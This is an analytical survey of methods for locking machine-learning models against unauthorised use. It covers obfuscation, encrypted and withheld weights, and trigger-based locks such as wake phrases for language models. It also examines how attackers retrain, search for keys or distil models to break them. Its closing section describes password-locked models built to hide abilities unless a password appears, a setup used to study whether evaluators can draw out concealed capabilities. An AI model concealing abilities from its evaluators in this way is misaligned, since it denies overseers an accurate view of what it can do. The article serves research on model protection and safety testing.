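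Cheng and colleagues' argument against extraction is weaker. They consider a second circuit, C₁, that computes the same function as C but mixes the check and the model together inseparably. They reason that a method for stripping the check out of iO(C) would also have to work on iO(C₁), and that this contradicts indistinguishability. But a method that worked equally well on both would not tell them apart, so there would be no contradiction. The proof needs a C₁ from which nobody can extract the model M, and they assume that one exists without showing it.

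*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts the known result that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, which leaks no more than any other program of the same size and function would. So if some program of that kind hides the model, iO(C) hides it as well. A circuit with M left out would hide the model, but it doesn't compute the same function as C. Every input has a valid signature, even though nobody can find it without the owner's key, and given such a pair, C returns M(x) while the circuit without M returns noise. A more specialised signature scheme might close this gap. As it stands, the theorem supports resistance to forgery much better than resistance to extraction.

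Vitalik notes that even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop people from copying a program, so the program can't rely on any record that a fresh copy would lack. A locked file therefore can't count its own uses or detect that a thousand people are sharing one permission. The owner has to do any counting when issuing permissions.

### How many authorised answers are too many

Their third theorem concerns an attacker who learns from authorised answers. Suppose M belongs to a class of functions with pseudo-dimension d, and the attacker sees N random inputs with their correct outputs and picks the function in the class that fits them best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of that function is at most ε if

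N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where C is a constant. The pseudo-dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which, with a suitable threshold at each, the class contains a function for every possible pattern of "above" and "below". Straight lines on a graph have a pseudo-dimension of 2.

With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3. For ε = 0.1, the bound is C × 1,003 / 0.01, or about 100,300C answers. For ε = 0.05, it is C × 1,003 / 0.0025, or about 401,200C. Halving ε quadruples the bound, whatever C is. Since ε is a squared error, an attacker who wants to halve the typical error has to divide ε by four, which multiplies the bound by 16. Cutting the risk of failure, δ, by a factor of 100 has much less effect, adding less than 5 to the 1,003.

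Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a limit of this form. That is right as far as it goes, but staying below the limit doesn't make the owner safe. The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for the attacker, and a cleverer attacker may need far fewer. There are several reasons to expect this:

- The theorem has the attacker draw inputs at random. A real one can choose the most informative questions, as the distillers who targeted Claude's reasoning did.
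- The growth with 1/ε² may be pessimistic for the attacker. For classification tasks where the class contains the true model, Cheng and colleagues note that the requirement grows roughly with 1/ε, so halving ε only about doubles it.
- The attacker in the theorem makes no use of the locked weights. Someone who has most of θ* has to learn only the missing part, which is a much smaller class of functions.

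The theorem would apply equally to an attacker who had only an API account, so it isn't specific to locks. It is also hard to apply to large models. The pseudo-dimension of a neural network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so for 70 billion weights and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 7 trillion answers, again times C. Alpaca, which started from LLaMA's pretrained weights, needed only 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model to become useful, though it wasn't an exact copy of that model. An owner who used this formula to limit queries would set the limit much too high.

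The theorem requires that the attacker's class of functions contain M and that the attacker find the best fit in that class. An attacker who knows the architecture can meet the first condition. Training a large network isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, but in practice it usually gets close enough to be useful.

### Obfuscation at the scale of a model

Cheng and colleagues don't propose iO as a practical method, and it currently needs too much computation to be one. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026), running a program under the most conservative constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The size of the obfuscated program alone once made iO impractical. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* mentions early constructions whose output grew with s^10.92, where s is the size of the original program, and an improvement to s⁵. A model with 70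 billion weights does at least 70 billion multiplications for each token. If each multiplication counts as a single logic gate, s⁵ is about 10⁵⁴. With some newer methods, the output grows almost in proportion to the original program, so the main obstacle now is the enormous fixed overhead of each step.

The fastest-moving work is on a design called Diamond iO. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that they have made one slow stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That stage now takes a negligible share of the total time, but the rest is still so slow that they call iO "far from practical". PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, planned in its *Machina iO* roadmap the first obfuscation of a program with 64 or more bits of input for the third quarter of 2026. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, 64 bits is enough for a four-token prompt, and the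 program would be far simpler than a language model.

Faster designs are also less certain to be secure. Diamond iO depends on a new assumption that a mathematical problem is hard. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind most cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say that all current lattice-based candidates need new and non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken. A newer approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small pieces with equivalent ones. No one has proved that breaking it would require solving a well-studied problem. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it a "wild and risky bet", given how many earlier attempts to hide secrets in readable code have failed. Its developers hope that AI can compress decades of attacks and repairs into a few years. Even if they succeed,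 the method would still have to scale from small circuits to models with billions of weights.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows computation on encrypted data, is closer to use. Cheng and colleagues describe a version in which the owner publishes the model with its weights encrypted. The user runs it and gets an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. They estimate that this makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between nearly three hours and eleven and a half days. In the basic version the owner also sees the answers, so the user loses much of the privacy that was the reason for running the model locally. Cheng and colleagues suggest a way to use the method despite the slowdown. The owner serves the model by API as usual, and a customer who suspects cheating runs the protected copy to check the answer.

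Both of OML's provable routes also rely on ordinary cryptography staying secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are not affected, so a new lock could use one of their signature schemes. The two companies can move their own systems to the new standards because they control them, and they plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But an owner can't replace the signature check in a model that people have already downloaded. If someone breaks the scheme ten years later, they can issue themselves permissions for every surviving copy.

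The one system that Cheng and colleagues actually built, OML 1.0, gives up on permission in advance and uses fingerprints to catch misuse afterwards.

### The cheapest way around

An attacker doesn't have to defeat a lock at its strongest point. Let q be the quality that would satisfy the attacker. The strength of a lock is then the lowest of four costs:

strength(q) = min { K, R(q), D(q), B(q) }

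Here K measures the resources, including data, computing and queries, needed to find the key or forge permissions, R(q) those needed to retrain the missing or damaged part of the locked model, D(q) those needed to distil an authorised copy, and B(q) those needed to reach the same quality from a public base model. Only K doesn't depend on q, because the key gives full quality at once.

The lowest cost depends on the attacker. For an insider with the key, K is zero, so the lock's other properties don't matter. A licensed customer can distil the authorised copy, and an outsider with enough suitable data can retrain the locked copy.

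B(q) is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the lock. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a public model on 10,000 labelled examples and locks the result with a key nobody will guess. A competitor with the same public model and 10,000 similar examples can train its own version for about what the firm paid, and perhaps less if it accepts slightly lower quality. The lock can't raise the competitor's cost above that amount. A lock can protect more value in a model trained from scratch at great expense, although good public models limit how much.

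Papers on locking often report the model's accuracy without the key first. This figure shows how well the locked model works for someone who makes no effort to break the lock, but it doesn't measure how much effort breaking it would take. For example, in Wang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier lock called NNSplitter held a model to 10 percent accuracy on a ten-digit recognition task, the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on a different set of images, the locked model reached 93.4 percent without the key.

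A test of a lock's strength must let an attacker try to break it, then report the quality reached and the data, computing and queries used. It must also compare the result with that of an attacker who has the same resources and a public base model but no locked file. If the attacker with the locked file does better, the file has revealed part of what the lock was meant to protect. If that attacker does worse, the lock may have held, but a sensible attacker would discard the file and start from the public model. The same test works for locks meant only to prevent fine-tuning or block a single ability, with q measured on whatever the owner wanted to prevent.

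## Locks whose key is a withheld part of the weights

The simplest way to lock a model is to remove a small part of the trained network, release the rest, and give the removed values to authorised users as the key. Researchers have shown convincingly that this can disable a model, but they have done much less to show that an outsider can't restore the model without the key.

### Why a few weights can disable a network

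Engineers often shrink neural networks by pruning unimportant weights. Some networks keep nearly all their accuracy after losing 90 percent of their weights, so they must depend heavily on the few that remain. *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to lock a network by removing the important weights instead.

One of their test models, an image-recognition network called ResNet-164, correctly classified 76.02 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing a random 5 percent of the network lowered accuracy to 62.79 percent, while removing the 5 percent they judged most important lowered it to 1.01 percent, about the same as guessing.

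A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern. The method measures each filter's importance by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, because large weights amplify their inputs and so tend to have the most influence on the answer. It removes the filters with the highest norms, along with the weights in the next layer that take in their outputs. The rule needs no training data, and the owner can apply it to a finished model.

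Size is only a rough guide to importance, and an owner with data can test neurons directly. But testing every possible set is impractical, since there are more than 75 million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 100. *PrivDNN* (2026), which encrypts a few "core neurons" and leaves the rest readable, instead selects neurons one at a time. It tries each remaining neuron, keeps the one that gives the best score, and repeats, which takes 490 tests to choose 5 neurons out of 100.

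Damage also builds up with depth, because each layer works on the faulty output of the one before. CoreLocker trained 80 simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, then removed 0.002 percent of the weights. Most of the networks with more than 9 hidden layers and more than 5,000 neurons per layer fell to about 10 percent accuracy, which is chance for ten digits.

### A worked example

Take a layer with four inputs and two outputs, a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The higher score is the answer.

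cat = 3.0x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.1x₃ + 0.3x₄

dog = 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 2.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

Suppose a photo of a cat produces the inputs (2, 1, 1, 1) and a photo of a dog produces (1, 1, 2, 1). The owner chooses the two largest weights, 3.0 and 2.5, as the key and sets them to zero.

| Weights in use | Cat photo (cat score, dog score) | Dog photo (cat score, dog score) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 6.4, 3.0 | 3.3, 5.4 | cat, dog |
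| Key set to zero | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | dog, dog |
| Key restored | 6.4, 3.0 | 3.3, 5.4 | cat, dog |
| Both gaps filled with 2.0 | 4.4, 2.5 | 2.3, 4.4 | cat, dog |

The locked layer answers "dog" both times, so it does no better than chance. Restoring the key brings back every score exactly. The last row shows an attacker's attempt to fill the gaps. The scores differ from the owner's, but both answers are right, and any two equal values above 0.1 would also have worked. A real network has too many gaps to fill by guessing, but an attacker can fill them by training the network.

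### Encrypting every weight

An owner can avoid choosing weights by encrypting all of them. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, use one master key to generate a separate secret kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. They flip the bits of wᵢ wherever kᵢ has a 1, an operation written ⊕, and then replace the result using a fixed lookup table, the S-box:

w′ᵢ = Sbox[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

An authorised user reverses the two steps:

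wᵢ = InvSbox[w′ᵢ] ⊕ kᵢ

The S-box comes from AES, a widely used standard cipher. The master key stays small even for large models, whereas a key made of withheld weights grows with the model.

Alam and colleagues tested Deep-Lock on three small image networks, the largest with 1,250,858 weights. The right key restored the original accuracy, and 100 random wrong keys gave chance accuracy on average. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights again for every query, so no unlocked copy stays in memory between queries. However, the network still needs readable weights while it runs, so during a query they are as exposed as those of any other encrypted model.

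Repeated decryption also takes time. The delay was small for the two smaller networks but more noticeable for the largest, and a model with 70 billion weights is about 56,000 times larger than that one. Locking only some neurons leaves less to decrypt and can also give finer control. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts neurons according to the task they serve, so an owner can unlock some abilities and keep others locked.

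### How AdaLoc updates a locked model

Fine-tuning causes a problem for most of these locks. Owners regularly train their models on new data, and training a locked model can repair the damage that the lock depends on. The owner then has to lock the model again and send everyone a new file. AdaLoc, the scheme for which Wang and colleagues wrote their formal definition of a lock, avoids this by changing only the key:

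1. The owner ranks the neurons or filters in each layer by ℓ1 norm and takes the top 5 percent. Their positions and weights form the key.
2. To teach the model a new task, the owner trains it on new data but lets only the weights in the key change. All the other weights stay frozen.
3. The owner sets the key's weights to zero in the copy that it distributes. Users who already have the locked file don't need another, because the frozen part is the same.
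4. An authorised user receives the new key and writes its values into the gaps.

The frozen part never learns the new task, so the update can't repair it. This is useful only if training 5 percent of the network works about as well as training all of it. Wang and colleagues argue that it can, because neurons with large weights tend to pass on stronger signals, which lead to larger changes during training. Full fine-tuning would therefore change mostly the same weights.

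Their results on images support this. They adapted three networks pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 and Flowers-102. In all nine cases, AdaLoc with the key either beat full fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it. On CIFAR-100, for example, a DenseNet-121 scored 81.14 percent with the key, 1.02 percent without it, and 81.97 percent after full fine-tuning. The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. A ResNet-152 scored 88.88 percent on CIFAR-100 when the owner trained the top 5 percent of neurons, but only 28.57 percent with a random 5 percent.

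A smaller key was enough for simpler tasks. With only 1 to 4 percent of the neurons in the key, results were good on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but not on CIFAR-100. Five percent of a ResNet-152's roughly 60 million weights is about 3 million numbers, or 12 megabytes at four bytes each. Wang and colleagues say a trusted application usually has around 10 megabytes of secure memory, and they suggest storing the key at half precision to save space.

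The language results are weaker. On TweetEval, a test of sentiment in tweets, training only the key scored 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, AdaLoc slightly beat full fine-tuning, about 62 percent to 61. But full fine-tuning was a poor baseline here, since guessing gets about 50 percent and models of this kind normally score around 90 percent after full fine-tuning. Without the key, the score of BERT, an early language model, fell from 87.2 to 25.3 percent when sorting news articles into four classes.

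### What the AdaLoc bounds assume

Wang and colleagues also offer mathematical support for both halves of the scheme. To explain why removing the key disables the model, they bound the variance of its output, a measure of how widely the output can spread. If the owner removes a fraction α of each layer's weights, starting with the largest, the main term of the bound shrinks by at least a factor of

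(1 − α)^L

where L is the number of layers. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, this is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. The real reduction is probably larger, because the largest 5 percent of weights account for more than 5 percent of the variance.

But a smaller spread doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Halving both scores for the cat photo in the worked example, from 6.4 and 3.0 to 3.2 and 1.5, still gives "cat". The theorem also assumes that the weights in each layer are independent and average zero. That is reasonable for random starting weights, but training makes the weights depend on each other. The evidence that removing the key ruins accuracy therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

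A second bound concerns updates. Let θ̂ be the weights after full fine-tuning and θ̃ the weights after training only the key. The outputs of the two models differ by at most ε if

‖θ̃ − θ̂‖ ≤ ε / (B_σ^(L−1) · B_θ^(L−1) · B_x)

Here B_x limits the size of the input, B_σ limits how steeply the activation function can rise, and B_θ limits how much a layer can stretch what it receives. If all three are 1, the permitted distance is ε at any depth. If B_θ is 2 instead and the network has 10 layers, the permitted distance is ε/2⁹, or ε/512, which would be very hard to meet.

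Wang and colleagues say that B_θ is often no more than 1 in practice. They checked the bound on two older image networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the distance was 0.51, below the limit of 0.96. However, they estimated the constants from network statistics such as averages, and a strict guarantee would need the largest possible values.

These bounds describe either the owner's locked model or the model an authorised user receives. None of them limits how much accuracy an attacker can regain by training.

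### Can a thief retrain the missing part?

One objection to withholding weights is that someone with suitable data can train replacements. AdaLoc's results strengthen it by showing that training 5 percent of a network can be enough to teach it a new task. An attacker can also see which 5 percent is missing.

In the CoreLocker paper, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has only a limited amount of data resembling the owner's, because anyone with plenty of it could train a competitive model independently and would have little reason to steal this one. This assumption is fair when data is the scarce resource. The lock should then be judged by how much an attacker can do with a little data.

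In the paper's tests, an attacker used part of the CIFAR-10 training data to fine-tune networks that the lock had reduced to about 10 percent accuracy. With 2,500 images, the attacker regained 15 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on the network. With 5,000 images, it regained 24 to 30 points, reaching at most about 40 percent accuracy, compared with about 94 percent for the original models. The paper does not give a computing budget. Pruning the locked networks by up to 40 percent recovered at most about one point on a set of clothing pictures. Pruning was unlikely to help much because it can't supply the missing values.

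Forty percent accuracy is a poor result for an attacker with 5,000 images. Training an ordinary image network from scratch on that many CIFAR-10 pictures usually gives well over 60 percent. The attacker in this test would have done better without the locked file, so the test provides little evidence about what a competent attacker could get from it.

The result may have been poor because training never restored the missing neurons. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, ordinary training may never change them, because each set receives its training signal through the other. An attacker can avoid this by setting the missing weights to small random numbers before training.

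The attack on Deep-Lock has a similar flaw. Alam and colleagues gave the attacker 10 percent of the training data, and accuracy never rose above chance on any of the three networks. For the handwritten digits, that is 6,000 images, enough to train a small network from scratch to more than 95 percent accuracy. The scrambled weights were evidently a terrible starting point, so the file gives the attacker no help. But the attacker can replace them with random weights and train normally, so the lock can't make recovery harder than training from scratch.

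Wang and colleagues report that AdaLoc restricts unauthorised use even when the attacker fine-tunes with up to 20 percent of the training data, which would be 10,000 images for CIFAR-100. They state no computing budget for this attacker either. They also leave out attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc selects its key, although any attacker can find the key's positions from the zeros in the weights.

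Their most striking comparison tests what happens when the owner updates a locked model. They locked a ResNet-152 that could recognise handwritten digits, adapted it to three other image collections, and measured its accuracy without the key. AdvParams, one of the earlier locks in the comparison, disables a model by making carefully chosen changes to some of its weights. NNSplitter withholds a small secret block of weights.

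| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

This is strong evidence that an owner can update an AdaLoc model without accidentally unlocking it, but weaker evidence that the lock resists theft. With the earlier locks, fine-tuning changed the locked model itself, which learned to classify the new images. With AdaLoc, fine-tuning changed only the key, which an unauthorised user doesn't have, so the 1.02 percent is the accuracy of a model that never learned CIFAR-100. A thief who fine-tuned all of its weights on the full dataset might reach an accuracy much closer to that of models with the earlier locks.

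In the tests that started from ImageNet models, an attacker could also get around the lock by using the public original. AdaLoc freezes everything outside the key, so apart from any new output layer, the locked file is a public model with 5 percent of its weights set to zero. An attacker can copy the missing values from the original, then fine-tune the network for the owner's task as the owner did. Wang and colleagues' own baseline, which used neither the key nor the locked file, reached 87.35 percent for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, and an attacker with the full dataset would likely get a similar result. An attacker with less data would do worse, but because of the missing data rather than the lock.

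### What changes with a language model

Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on models that classify images or short texts. They leave large language models to future work and warn that keys may be less stable for generative models, because these models' abilities may be spread more widely through the network.

The CoreLocker results are weak evidence of this. Removing 1 percent of the weights of a ResNet-164 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.0 to 24.4 percent. Removing 1 percent from a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, lowered its accuracy only from 81.4 to 65.0 percent. Removing 5 percent lowered the transformer's accuracy to 1.4 percent, so the lock still worked but needed a bigger key.

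The damage caused by removing part of a model is a poor guide to how hard that part is to replace. In 2024 researchers at Apple and the University of Notre Dame found that setting a single weight to zero in a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model stopped it from producing sensible text. That weight would still make a bad key, because an attacker who found which weight was missing could try different values until the model worked again.

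Accuracy without the key is also harder to interpret for a language model than for an image classifier. A 100-class image classifier that scores 1 percent is useless, but a damaged language model might fail at mathematics and still write passable advertising copy. An owner would need to test many abilities, both on the locked file and after an attacker had tried to repair it.

The biggest difference is that someone who steals a language model is more likely to lack computing power than data. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, which is abundant on the internet and much easier to get than computing power. The reply to the retraining objection assumes that anyone with enough data doesn't need the stolen model, but a file with 95 percent of the trained weights could save the attacker most of the computing.

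Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 12 days at 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for one modern AI chip, though the model would need several chips to fit in memory. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, 2,000 times as many. Withholding 5 percent of the weights would barely slow down a company if a billion tokens were enough to make up for the missing weights, but would protect the model well if it took a trillion. Tests on image classifiers don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

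### After the customer has the key

A customer who receives the key and writes it into the file has the full model, and the owner can't lock it again. Wang and colleagues therefore use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect the key.

They also recommend changing the key after each update, so that a leaked key won't unlock later versions, though it will still unlock the version it was made for. With AdaLoc, an old key may also help an attacker reach the new version, because the 95 percent of the network outside the key is the same in both. A former customer could start from the old key and train the same 5 percent on similar new data, which is how the owner made the update.

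If every customer receives the same withheld weights, the owner can't tell from a leaked key who leaked it. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give each customer a different lock. The owner adds the lock by editing a few weights directly, without training data or retraining. The key is a small patch of coloured pixels that the user pastes into the corner of every image.

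The owner first replaces one filter with random weights, to serve as a detector. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 256 channels has 2,304 weights, and a random pattern of that many numbers is very unlikely to match anything in a natural image. The owner then optimises a patch to match the pattern, and edits later layers to carry the detector's signal to the end of the network.

There, the owner replaces the original bias b, a list of constants that the network adds to its final scores, with disruptive random values d. The owner also gives the incoming signal the weights

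c = (b − d) / γ

where γ is the strength of the signal that the correct patch produces. With the patch, the network adds d + γc, which equals b, and works normally. Without it, the network adds only d. If one entry of b is 1, the disruptive value is 9 and γ is 4, then c is −2, and the patch restores 9 + 4 × (−2) = 1.

An attacker needs γ to recover b, as Sutton and colleagues argue, but γ is a single number, and both d and c are in the file. An attacker who finds the right channel can try different values of γ, compute d + γc for each, and check the results on a few labelled images. Sutton and colleagues present this lock as the simplest version of their method and recommend combining several detectors and disruptors and disguising the edits. They do not develop the disguises in detail, so it is unclear how much these measures would slow an attacker down.

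Sutton and colleagues tested the lock on widely used image classifiers and object detectors. With the patch, authorised users generally get performance close to the original model's. The paper's robustness tests measure how strongly the lock's detector still responds to the correct patch after pruning or fine-tuning. They show whether a customer's key will still work after ordinary changes to the model, but not whether an attacker could train the network to work without the patch.

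The lock can't guarantee security once a key leaks. The owner can put a new lock in future copies without retraining, and because each customer has a different patch, a leaked one may identify the customer it came from. But anyone who has both the leaked patch and the matching file can keep using that model.

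## Locks whose key is part of the input

In Sutton and colleagues' lock, the user adds the coloured patch to the input, and the model file itself is complete. Owners more often make this kind of lock by training the model on examples that contain the key, paired with good answers, and examples without the key, paired with refusals or wrong answers. After enough training, the model performs well only when the key is present.

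The result is a backdoor, a flaw that attackers have planted in neural networks for years. Attackers usually slip examples with a hidden trigger into the training data. The finished model then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, when it does whatever the attacker taught it. A locked model does the reverse, behaving normally only when the input contains the trigger and failing otherwise. Owners also plant triggers to prove that a copy is theirs, but those models work for everyone. Since locks and backdoors use the same mechanism, any tool for finding or removing backdoors may also break locks.

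### Wake words for language models

Su and colleagues, whose lock is meant to make a stolen API key useless, start from a company's private set of questions x and answers y. They put a wake phrase t, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", in front of about 90 percent of the questions and keep the correct answers. They leave the other 10 percent of the questions alone but replace the answers with a refusal such as "Sorry, I don't know." Fine-tuning then reduces the sum of two average errors, where L measures the gap between the model's output and the target:

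L(f(t + x; θ), y) + L(f(x; θ), refusal)

The first term trains the model on the task, and the second trains it to refuse. The split is uneven because a stock refusal is much easier to learn than agriculture or law, two of the subjects Su and colleagues tested. They also keep plain questions paired with correct answers out of the training set, since these would train the model to answer without the phrase. The phrase works only in the position it had during training. They locked six open models and one commercial model, GPT-4o mini, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API.

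Ruixiang Tang and colleagues proposed much the same thing in 2024 under the name "key prompt". Their model refuses all instructions unless the prompt includes the key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses the two kinds of training example and also applies secret transforms, similar to rotations, to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. It is designed to support several keys at once.

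### Edited pictures and small patterns

Su and colleagues took their idea from a lock for image models. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use as the key an instruction to an image editor, such as "with oil pastel". A public image-generating model G redraws a training picture x according to the instruction, and the owner blends the result with the original:

x′ = (1 − γ)x + γ · G(x, key)

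Here γ sets how much of the redrawn version goes into the blend. The owner edits 95 percent of the training pictures in this way and keeps their labels, but leaves the other 5 percent unedited and gives them wrong labels. An authorised user has to run every new picture through the same editor with the same instruction and settings, so each answer requires a few steps of image generation as well as the classification.

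Gao and colleagues also mention FMLock, a method for locking foundation models proposed at about the same time. They say its key is a single pattern of random noise that the owner adds to the training examples. They expect an edit that varies by picture to withstand attacks better than one fixed pattern.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Backdoor*, use a fixed pattern of 3 by 3 pixels as the key, which they propose to derive from tiny manufacturing differences in an authorised user's chip. They train the model on pictures with the pattern and correct labels, and on plain pictures, each with a random wrong label.

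*Preventing AI misuse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a third design, in which researchers used a secret key to scramble small blocks of pixels in every training image. Users then scramble their own images the same way before classifying them.

| Lock and test | Ordinary model | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLock, average over several image collections | 93.94% | 92.28% | 5.72% |
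| Authority Backdoor, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% |
| Authority Backdoor, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 76.35% | 69.90% | 13.74% |
| Scrambled pixels, block size 2 | 95.45% | 94.70% | 34.39% |
| Scrambled pixels, block size 8 | 95.45% | 86.98% | 15.70% |

ModelLock's average includes some weak results. One network, locked with the key "with baseball in the background", still classified 48.52 percent of plain pet photographs correctly. Gao and colleagues also locked two models that detect diseases in chest X-rays. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, both models scored 0.84 before locking, and 0.70 and 0.62 afterwards without the key. That is a real loss of quality, but a thief would still have a model that does better than chance.

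All of these models classify or label pictures. There is less work on models that generate them. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of model-level protections that act before misuse as one of the gaps in that field.

### What a wrong answer gives away

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives about 10 percent accuracy, but the Authority Backdoor model gets 6.02 percent, and several ModelLock models get 0.00 percent. A model that scores reliably below chance has learned something about the right answer, because it picks that answer less often than guessing would.

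In ModelLock, the wrong label is an extra class that the owner adds. A locked CIFAR-10 model puts almost every plain picture into this eleventh class, so its accuracy on them is zero. An attacker with the weights can ignore the eleventh score and take the highest of the other ten. This may work badly, because the model was never trained to rank the other ten classes on plain pictures. But the zero accuracy doesn't show whether it would work, and Gao and colleagues don't try it in either of the two attacks they report.

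The random labels in Authority Backdoor cause a different problem. A network that learned them perfectly would give the right class a probability of 0 and each of the nine wrong classes 1/9, so an attacker could find the answer by picking the class with the lowest score. Yang and colleagues' network is well short of this. They estimate that its final features carry about 0.1 bits of information about a plain picture's label, compared with the 3.3 bits needed to identify one class out of ten, though they still see faint groupings by class in those features. In a variant meant to resist fine-tuning, they add a penalty for every correct answer on a plain picture, which pushes accuracy below 1 percent. This may also make the right class easier to pick out, because the penalty pushes its score further down.

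### Finding a key that works

In these image locks, something similar to the key may work nearly as well as the key itself, because the network recognises the key much as it recognises objects in images. A password, by contrast, fails completely if one character is wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the image editor and its settings but has to guess the instruction. On the pet photographs, guessed instructions gave an average accuracy of 62.82 percent against a lock based on painting style, compared with about 92 percent for the correct instruction. A second attacker had ten edited pictures from the training set and asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, what instruction might have produced them. This raised the average to 68.48 percent.

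The owner can add a private modification to the editor, which cut these figures to 6.46 and 37.19 percent. But Gao and colleagues suggest downloading the modification from a public site such as Hugging Face. The secret is then the owner's choice of file, and an attacker can download the same public files and try them.

Yang and colleagues attacked their own lock more directly with two standard tools for recovering backdoor triggers, which restored only 31.10 and 34.77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both tools look for a trigger that sends every picture to one class, which this lock does not have. They then tailored a search to the lock, looking for any small pattern that made the model's answers correct. This reached 94.26 percent, slightly higher than the accuracy with the real key. On the three simpler image collections, the search came within four percentage points of the real key's accuracy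 for all four network designs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached only 9.42 to 47.53 percent, clearly below the real key in every case. The attacker in these tests had labelled pictures but not the owner's pattern or the chip it came from, so tying the key to hardware made no difference to these attacks.

### What the certificate covers

Yang and colleagues respond with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to a picture can't change the model's answer. They train the network on pictures with random noise of strength σ. In use, the network classifies many noisy copies of each picture and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins at least a share p of the votes, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter it:

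R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, R is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one colour pixel from black to white changes the input by √3, or about 1.73. This is more than R, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The guarantee also can't exclude other patterns as large as the real key, only smaller ones. The key has to change the answer from wrong to right, so it must be a larger change than R on every picture it unlocks.

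The evidence that the hardened lock resists the tailored search comes from experiments. On CIFAR-10, the search gave the attacker 14.18 percent accuracy, about the same as using no key (14.34 percent). Yang and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which changed the pattern the network expects. They don't make clear whether the attacker searched afresh against the hardened network, as a real attacker would.

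The hardening also lowers accuracy for authorised users, from 94.13 to 78.48 percent on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardened ResNet-18 scored 18.52 percent with the key and 12.18 percent without it, so paying customers would gain very little from their key.

The certificate covers changes to the picture, but someone who holds the weights can change the weights instead. Yang and colleagues tested this only lightly, by fine-tuning the variant that has the added penalty on 100 plain images for 10 passes. Accuracy without the key stayed under 1 percent, but the attacker in the CoreLocker tests had far more images.

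### The password-locked models

Much better evidence on fine-tuning comes from research on safety testing rather than theft protection. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities could bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. The researchers built models with hidden abilities of known strength to find out.

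They started with openly available models of about 7 billion weights and, for most tasks, first fine-tuned them to improve performance. They then trained each model to give strong answers when a password surrounded the prompt and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model. The resulting model works like an input-key lock, though it was built for a different purpose. Finally, they fine-tuned the locked models without the password on varying numbers of demonstrations (problems with good answers).

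| Task | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Recovery without the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | GPT-4 | Near the full level, most of it often from one demonstration |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek 7B, mathematics version | GPT-4 | Near the full level, most of it often from one demonstration |
| Explaining a fault in a program | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Reference explanations | Fast at first, but well short of the full level |
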